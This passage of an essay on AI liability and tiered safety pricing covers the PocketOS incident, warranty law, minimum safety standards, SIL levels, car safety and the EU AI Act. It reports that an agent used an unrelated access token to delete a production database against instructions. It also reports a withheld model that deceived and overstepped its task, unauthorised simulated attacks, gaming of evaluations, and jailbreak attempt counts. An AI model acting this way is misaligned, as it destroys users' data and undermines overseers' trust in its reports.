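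According to Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company hosting the data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the recent backups appeared to be gone too. The next day, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that Saturday helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

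Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that Railway later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. The remaining harm was mostly lost time and disrupted business, the kind of loss that the law is least willing to compensate.

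PocketOS's most obvious claims would be against Cursor and Railway. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users solely responsible for code they let the agent run without review. ConductAtlas' *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption* reports that this clause was in force by 30 April, six days after the deletion, and dates that version of the terms to January. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched on automatic execution. Cursor's current terms also exclude lost profits and cap its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a business that paid $200 a month could recover at most $1,200.

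Railway's terms also limit its warranties and the damages it will pay. After a different outage, a customer named youngsuk-kim asked Railway for compensation in *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*. Railway replied that formal SLAs were available to customers spending $5,000 a month, so smaller customers depended on its discretion for refunds.

A court might also divide the blame. Cursor's agent broke an instruction not to take destructive actions. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and Abdelwahab concedes that its process made it too easy to create a token with more access than needed. PocketOS had left that token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere.

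The rental firms could sue PocketOS if their contract with it allowed that, and stranded drivers could ask the rental firms for refunds. None of them had agreed to Cursor's terms, but the economic loss rule would probably stop them from suing Cursor or Anthropic. They could try to avoid the rule by arguing that deleted data is damaged property, but American courts disagree on whether it is. The new EU directive wouldn't have helped either, because the companies aren't individuals, the data was for professional use, and a driver's lost time isn't covered damage.

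Crane contacted lawyers, but Crane, Railway and Tom's Hardware don't mention any compensation. As far as is known, Railway covered the cost of the recovery, and PocketOS and its customers bore the losses from the disruption. Cursor's terms sent disputes to arbitration until August, so a claim could have been resolved privately.

### Does publishing a failure rate protect the provider?

A published failure rate gives a provider some protection against claims from the buyer. A business that buys a 1% tier and sees 1% of its tasks fail has received what it paid for. If the business used that tier to handle reports of gas leaks, the published rate also helps victims show that it was careless, since it knew the risk and could have bought a safer tier.

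But an advertised failure rate can also bind the provider. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a factual statement about a product can become an express warranty if it forms part of the bargain, and "as is" normally excludes only implied warranties. A buyer of a tier advertised at 0.1% could therefore have a claim if the real rate was 1%. To reduce this risk, a provider might call the figure an estimate and state in the contract that only the signed agreement counts.

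A published failure rate is a much weaker defence against claims by strangers, who probably never saw it. Under the directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. An English court took a similar view under the old law in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus and that they couldn't then detect it, but the public had never accepted that risk, so the court found the infected blood defective. A failure rate on a page for software developers wouldn't lower the public's expectations much.

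A low price may affect what people can expect, but only to a degree. The directive doesn't list price among the circumstances courts must consider, although the list isn't exhaustive. It says that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so offering a 0.1% tier doesn't automatically make the 1% tier defective. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), an American appeals court said that price mattered in judging a van's design, because it might be unreasonable to require a change that added little safety and priced the van out of its market.

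Courts have also dealt with safety features sold as extras, which are the closest parallel to a strict tier. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a bus company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm, and one of its buses backed into a driver in the depot. The driver had no say in the purchase. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer knew the alarm was available, the bus was reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer could weigh the risk. But in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the maker of an industrial press couldn't rely on the buyer to add a safety guard.

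An AI provider would want a court to follow the New York ruling. The provider would have a good argument if a large company knowingly chose the cheap tier to sort newsletters, but a much weaker one if the buyer was a small clinic that couldn't judge the risk.

A provider is in the worst position if it knows about a danger and leaves out a cheap remedy. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The evidence showed that Ford knew from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and could have made it safer for a few dollars a car. A provider that reserved a nearly free check for its expensive tier would invite the same accusation. It could more plausibly argue that cost justified leaving out a human review at $1 a task.

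In most EU member states, a provider can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. Publishing a failure rate could also weaken that defence. But keeping the rate secret is risky too. A court can order the provider to hand over its test results, and hiding a known danger can support claims for failure to warn or fraud. A provider that never tests has no results to hand over, but a victim could argue that selling an untested product was negligent.

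## Should some level of safety be the same at every price?

Some level of safety should probably be the same at every price, at least when the protection is cheap or the people at risk never chose the tier. A very strict minimum is harder to defend, because it could take away services that poorer users rely on.

### Lifeboats for first class

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the Titanic had enough lifeboats for first class, while "steerage was expected to go down with the ship". Most people who object to unequal access to lifeboats wouldn't object to first class having better restaurants. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *Market Failure, Common Interests, and the Titanic Puzzle*, asks what makes lifeboats different.

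Drivers already pay extra for safer tyres, so it can't be right that safety should never be for sale. Wolff imagines a ship on which passengers in any class could pay a supplement for more safety. Few people would worry if a rich passenger chose not to pay, but many would worry that poor passengers would nearly always go without, because food and bills feel more urgent than a small chance of disaster.

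Wolff doesn't think this settles the matter, because the same reasoning could justify making everyone eat the same food. His stronger argument is that people who make decisions for others may take more risks when they are protected themselves. A captain who is sure of a lifeboat may steer a riskier course, so steerage passengers could be safer on a ship with no lifeboats than on one with lifeboats only for first class. Similarly, if an AI provider's largest customers buy a tier in which human reviewers catch the model's mistakes, they could have less reason to demand a better model, and everyone on the cheap tier would lose the benefit of that pressure.

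Buyers also find it hard to learn about safety from experience. Someone who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere tomorrow, but a person may discover that a service is unsafe only after it has harmed them. Suppose a person asks a chatbot 20 questions a year. They have an 82% chance of seeing no failure that year if it fails on 1% of questions, and a 98% chance if it fails on 0.1%, so most users couldn't tell the two failure rates apart.

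In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can improve a market in which buyers can't judge quality, because sellers of better products otherwise struggle to charge more for them. But he warned that an industry allowed to write its own standard may set it too high. A large AI provider might welcome a minimum that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet.

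### When a minimum prices people out

Wolff also gives the case for letting people choose their level of safety. A single level makes some people pay for protection when they would rather spend the money on something else, and those people are likely to be poor. Without a subsidy, a rule meant to protect them could leave them worse off.

The effect of a minimum depends heavily on its level. In the earlier pricing example, there were two groups of buyers of equal size. One valued each unit of quality at 2 and the other at 3, and the seller made the most profit by cutting the cheap version's quality to 1. The table shows what happens if the law sets a minimum.

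| Legal minimum | Cheap version | Expensive version | Seller's profit from one buyer in each group | Net gain to the buyer of the expensive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quality 1 at a price of 2 | Quality 3 at a price of 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Quality 1.5 at a price of 3 | Quality 3 at a price of 7.5 | 4.875 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Quality 2 at a price of 4 | Quality 3 at a price of 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | Withdrawn | Quality 3 at a price of 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

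If the minimum is 2 or less, the first group gets a better product, but the seller raises the price by exactly what the improvement is worth to them. The second group gets the discount. If the minimum is above 2, the seller earns more by dropping the cheap version, so the first group gets no product and the second loses its discount.

A minimum safety level could help buyers more when sellers compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), Uri Ronnen modelled two rival sellers and found that a well-chosen minimum quality can leave every buyer better off, because it brings the two products closer in quality and so makes the sellers compete harder on price.

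### A free medical chatbot

Suppose a free chatbot wrongly reassures 3% of the people who ask it about symptoms that need urgent care. A nurse's review would cut this to 1% but cost $2 per conversation, and the company would close the service if the law required it.

Whether closing the chatbot would protect anyone depends on what its users would do instead. If people without advice fail to seek urgent care in 10% of urgent cases, closing it would raise the number of missed emergencies from 30 to 100 per 1,000 urgent cases. But if 80% of those people would otherwise call a nurse who misses 1% of emergencies, and the rest would get no advice, closing it would reduce the number to 28. The case for letting people choose a less reliable service is therefore strongest where they have no affordable alternative.

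Even there, users can't make much of a choice if they don't know the failure rate. A good compromise might be to keep the chatbot free but require protections that cost almost nothing per conversation, such as telling anyone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. A public health service could pay for the nurse's review if it wanted poorer users to have that too.

### An agent that handles other people's money

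When a letting agency uses an AI agent to return tenants' deposits, the agency chooses the tier and keeps the savings, but the tenants' money is at risk. The tenants are much like the stranger whose hotel booking an agent cancels, so the argument for letting buyers choose their own risk doesn't apply to them. The agency might pass on some savings through lower fees, but the landlord usually hires the agency and would probably benefit first.

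However, lost money is easier to replace than lost health. The law could make the agency repay every lost deposit, and carry insurance to cover this, instead of setting a failure rate. The agency would then have a reason to choose a suitable tier. But a tenant who waits three months for a $1,500 repayment may be unable to rent another flat in the meantime, so it would still be worth requiring a basic check on where each payment goes.

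Wolff's remedy is to make suppliers use what they sell. The agency might have to pay its staff through the same AI agent it uses for deposits. Wolff concedes that customers can't easily check whether a company does this, and that the company may rely on the product less than they do. For example, the agency could survive a missing payment that would leave a tenant homeless.

### Setting the failure rate by the danger

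Engineers who design industrial safety systems base the required level of safety on the danger, whatever the customer's budget. Their main standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals.

Safety engineers first decide what a safety function must do. In an example from IEC (2022), a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The engineers then compare how often an accident would happen without the valve with how often society would tolerate it. If the vessel would kill someone once in 10 years and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years, the valve must reduce the risk by a factor of 500. That puts it in the second of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

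Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives two sets of failure rates for these levels, one for functions used only in an emergency and one for functions in constant use.

| Level | Reduction in risk | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
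| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A factory owner can't choose SIL 1 for this valve just to save money, but could lower the level it needs by adding another protection, such as a separate relief valve. The level is set for each function rather than for each piece of equipment. For AI, this would mean setting one failure rate for returning deposits and another for sorting emails, even if the same model did both. The letting agency could meet the stricter rate for deposits partly by using software that blocks payments to unknown accounts.

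Today's agents would fall far short of even the lowest level, SIL 1. An agent that handles 20,000 tasks a month and fails on 0.1% of them averages one failure every 36 hours. If every failure were dangerous, that rate would be nearly 2,800 times the highest SIL 1 allows in continuous use.

The numbers are also less reliable for software than for valves. Testers can't directly measure such low failure rates in software, so its SIL mainly determines how rigorously developers must work. Rigorous development is weaker evidence of a low failure rate for an AI model, whose behaviour comes largely from training instead of a written design. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, has a rule that might transfer to AI more easily. It doesn't let anyone claim a rate below one dangerous failure in a billion hours for systems in constant use, however good the design looks. An AI regulator could likewise refuse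 to recognise advertised rates lower than the provider's tests can support.

### What happened with cars

American car buyers have had a minimum level of safety and the option to buy more. Every new car must meet federal crash standards, but manufacturers long sold newer safety features as extras.

Goddard, McDonald and colleagues examined 290 versions of popular 2021-model cars in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems in Top-Selling Vehicles in the United States*. About 30% lacked automatic emergency braking, and more expensive versions were more likely to have it. Upgrades that included at least one of three crash-avoidance features cost between $750 and $2,295, and some came with extras the buyer may not have wanted.

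Richer drivers got safer cars. In Maryland in 2007, cars in the richest fifth of postcodes were about twice as likely as those in the poorest fifth to have come with stability control, which helps prevent skids. This is partly because poorer people drive older cars, which also means that even a safety rule for new cars takes years to reach them.

The United States required stability control on all new cars from September 2011. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, had estimated that stability control would cost $111 per car, or $479 with the anti-lock brakes it needs, and that the rule would save 1,536 to 2,211 lives a year. NHTSA (2017) credited stability control with saving more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015, though that total includes lives saved in cars whose makers had fitted it voluntarily.

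Published ratings also seem to have made cars safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Assessing its own programme, IIHS estimates that design changes made in response saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It puts the benefits at nearly 900 times the cost, but it counts only the $600 million that insurers contributed, not what carmakers spent on the changes. According to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Safety versus luxury* (2026), ratings and a voluntary pledge by carmakers also spread automatic emergency braking, which halves front-to-rear crashes.

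Selling car safety features as options had the advantage of producing evidence of whether they worked. IIHS's *Sacrificing safety is not the way to make cars affordable* describes how regulators added features to the federal standards once those features had proved effective. An AI provider could likewise try a new check on its expensive tier first. But cars last many years, so a new safety feature spreads slowly, whereas a provider could switch on a proven check for every customer the same day. It would therefore have less excuse for reserving the check for customers who pay more.

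Cars are also a limited guide to the cost of AI safety. A feature that costs $111 adds little to the price of a car. F&I Magazine's *Auto safety features touted* reports an estimate that safety features have been worth 23 times what they cost. Adding human review at $1 per task to an agent that costs 2 cents per task would multiply its price by 51. The history of cars is therefore a much stronger argument for putting cheap protections in every tier than for making everyone buy the strictest tier.

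### A minimum for every tier

A safety floor would stop providers from leaving cheap protections out of their cheap tiers, and it would protect third parties even if the buyer didn't care about them. Its main drawback is that some services would become more expensive or disappear. A provider could evade it by calling the cheap tier a test version, or by forbidding medical and financial uses in its terms while knowing that many customers ignore those terms.

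A milder rule would require providers to sell safety features separately. The National Consumers League's *Safety is Not for Sale* (2026) asks Congress to impose this on carmakers and to make lifesaving features available on every version of a model. It gives the example of Tesla's Model Y, whose next version up cost $9,000 more than the cheapest and bundled safety features with unrelated comforts. Under such a rule, an AI provider would have to let a customer on the cheap tier buy a payment checker without also buying the most powerful model. This would help customers who want one protection, but not those who can't afford it.

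### The model OpenAI didn't release

Providers sometimes set a minimum themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

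OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI could have sold it at a discount for low-risk jobs, but withheld it from every customer. OpenAI also applies a minimum safety standard to its own staff's use, through an alignment test described in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that can block a model from internal use. This gives the company some of the shared interest that Wolff wants suppliers to have.

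In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response, and a competitor under pressure to catch up might release a similar model. GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale, although Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported that in simulations it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company that sets its own minimum safety level can decide which tests count, and can lower that level later without anyone else's approval.

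### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to a legal minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. This level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the Commission's *Recital 74*. Neither provision mentions price, so the approach resembles that of IEC 61508, but without numerical targets.

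These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026), but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as certain medical devices.

Both the chatbot and the letting agency's AI could escape the duties. A company that offers a general assistant may avoid the rules for medical devices if it doesn't intend the assistant for diagnosis or treatment. The Act's list includes scoring a tenant's credit but not returning a deposit. Systems put on the market before the duties begin are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider could launch a cheap tier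 in November 2027 and try to pass off later changes as minor.

### Publishing and testing each tier

Published failure rates would let buyers compare tiers and could embarrass providers into improving the worst ones, as crash ratings seem to have done with carmakers. They would do little to help someone who can afford only the cheap tier, or a tenant who never sees them. A provider could also make its rate look better by testing on easy tasks or defining failure narrowly.

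A rule requiring separate tests of each version sold would address a different problem. A compressed copy or the version served to free accounts can behave differently from the model that the provider tested, and so can the same model in another language. But a provider with four models, three levels of compression, two ways of access and five languages would have 120 combinations to test. At 3,000 tests each, enough to support a promised failure rate of 0.1% if none failed, it would have 360,000 results to grade. At 10 cents each, that would cost $36,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but perhaps not for a small company that hosts open models.

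A provider could evade this rule by describing a new version as a minor update, or by sending requests to a cheaper model once the tests were over. An independent tester could make that harder by buying ordinary accounts and repeating the tests without warning. The results might still be too favourable, because models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues.

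### Charging more for dangerous requests

A proposal called Risk Tokens would have providers classify requests and answers by danger, charge more for risky ones, and raise the price steeply for repeated attempts. It mainly targets misuse. Getting past a model's safeguards often takes 50 to 500 attempts, which currently cost only a few dollars in total.

Suppose the first risky request costs 1 cent and each further one costs 2% more than the last. The first 50 would cost 85 cents in total, but the first 500 would cost nearly $10,000. A researcher with a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous viruses would face the same bill, so the proposal suggests allowances and grants. Without them, charging this way would mean selling dangerous knowledge to whoever could afford it.

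An attacker could avoid most of the charge by opening more accounts. If 50 accounts made 10 attempts each, the total would fall to about $5.50. The attacker could also use a downloadable model, which no provider can charge for per request. And if the classifier flagged innocent customers by mistake, they would pay the charge and the provider would keep the money.

A charge might work better against accidental harm to third parties. In the hotel example, a regulator could charge the buyer for the average losses that its chosen tier causes strangers. This would make the strict tier worth buying, as would an insurance premium that reflected those losses. To set the charge, the regulator would need to know both tiers' failure rates and how much a typical failure costs a stranger. It could use the money to compensate the people harmed.
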